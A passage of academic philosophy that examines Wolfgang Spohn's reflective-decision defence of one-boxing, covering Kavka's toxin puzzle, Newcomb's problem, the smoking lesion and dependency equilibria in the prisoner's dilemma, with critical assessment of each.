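The golf analogy is good, but it supports less than it is meant to. A golfer who intends to stop her swing after hitting the ball plays bad shots because that intention affects how she swings before she hits it. If she swings intending to follow through, and a wasp makes her stop once the ball is in the air, the shot is unharmed. The analogy therefore shows that the golfer has a causal reason to intend to follow through, much as the agent has a causal reason to commit herself on Monday, but not that stopping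 would spoil a shot she has already hit. Stability doesn't favour taking one box in particular either. Someone who has defended dominance all her life has beliefs and intentions that fit together very well, and taking both boxes fits with them.

### Spohn's reflective decisions

Wolfgang Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he later thought that a causal theorist should take one box and could justify this without a pill or backward causation. Viger and colleagues consider his the only earlier defence of one-boxing directly relevant to theirs.

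*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) begins with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. This evening a scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and the money depends only on its reading, so you don't have to drink to get it. By noon you will therefore have no reason to drink, and because you know this in advance, you seem unable to form the intention.

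According to Spohn, the difficulty arises because the usual causal graphs contain acts and events but leave out the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If you decide at noon, the decision comes too late to influence the scanner, and you shouldn't drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. You should then decide to drink, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. At noon you drink without reconsidering, because for Spohn being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

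Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Ellery Eells had drawn a graph in which some unknown earlier state causes both the forecast and the agent's decision, and the decision causes her act. If she is aware of her decision, her act is no further evidence about the forecast, as in the tickle defence, so she should take both boxes. Spohn's graph leaves out the unknown state and has the decision itself cause both the forecast and the act, so the agent should decide to take one box.

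The smoking case shows how little Spohn changes causal decision theory. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with other causal theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, then on his view she shouldn't smoke, and if she is rational she won't even have the desire. Spohn still regards himself as a causal theorist because he counts an act's evidence about things it doesn't cause only where the agent's own decision is the common cause.

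Spohn gets back to an ordinary graph by removing the decision and drawing an arrow from the act to the forecast, although the forecast came first. The arrow represents their common cause and doesn't mean that the act influenced the past. He gives it this direction because an intervention on the act would delete an arrow from the forecast to the act, and with it the information about the common cause. Many causal theorists will say that this information ought to disappear. Spohn has to answer that the agent is choosing the decision and not just the act, which brings back the earlier disagreement about which variable a choice sets.

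Another weakness, which Spohn himself points out, is that the agent in Newcomb's problem seems to decide when she is already standing in front of the boxes, whereas the scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating. He says that people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that they often find on reflection that they had already made up their minds. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

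It is a serious weakness. If an agent finds that she has been a one-boxer all along, she can be pleased, but the discovery doesn't give her a reason to stay one now that the predictor has finished. If she finds that she has been a two-boxer all along, she seems to get no advice from Spohn's graph except that she should have been different. Spohn also argues that nobody can expect to decide twice about the same act, because the first decision would then not have been real. This describes a successful commitment, but it doesn't show that reconsidering would be irrational. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, which replies to Spohn, also recommends one box, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model, an approach it presents as more intuitive than his reflexive graphs.

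Spohn has extended his approach to the prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium holds the probabilities of the other player's moves fixed. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, lets them vary with the player's own move. Take any assignment of probabilities p to the possible pairs of moves. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for every move a that Ann might make and every alternative a′,

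Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's moves b and u is Ann's payoff, and if the same holds for Bob. When a move has no chance of happening, p(b | a′) is undefined, so Spohn approaches such cases through a series of assignments in which every pair of moves has some chance.

Joint giving is a dependency equilibrium of the token trade. As the chance that Bob matches Ann approaches certainty whichever move she makes, her expected payoff approaches $200 for giving and $100 for keeping. Joint keeping is also a dependency equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one. There are others in between. For example, if Bob gives with probability 75% when Ann gives and 25% when she keeps, both of her moves have an expected payoff of $150, so an evidential theorist is indifferent between them. The definition therefore permits cooperation but doesn't require it.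 It also allows any correlation between the players' moves, without explaining where one might come from.

When Spohn first thought of these equilibria in 1982, he dismissed them because they seemed to involve a causal loop, with Ann's move depending on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. Reflective decisions are supposed to remove the loop by placing the players' decisions, as well as their moves, in the causal model.

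What a player should do against her exact copy depends on when she decided. If she decided before the organiser copied her, her decision causes both moves, as in Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, and she should give. If each player decides after the copying, the template causes both decisions and neither decision causes the other, as in Eells's graph, and she should keep. Spohn could say that she was committed to giving all along, so the template already contained her decision. But if she can have been committed to giving without ever thinking about it, she can equally have been committed to taking one box when the predictor examined her.
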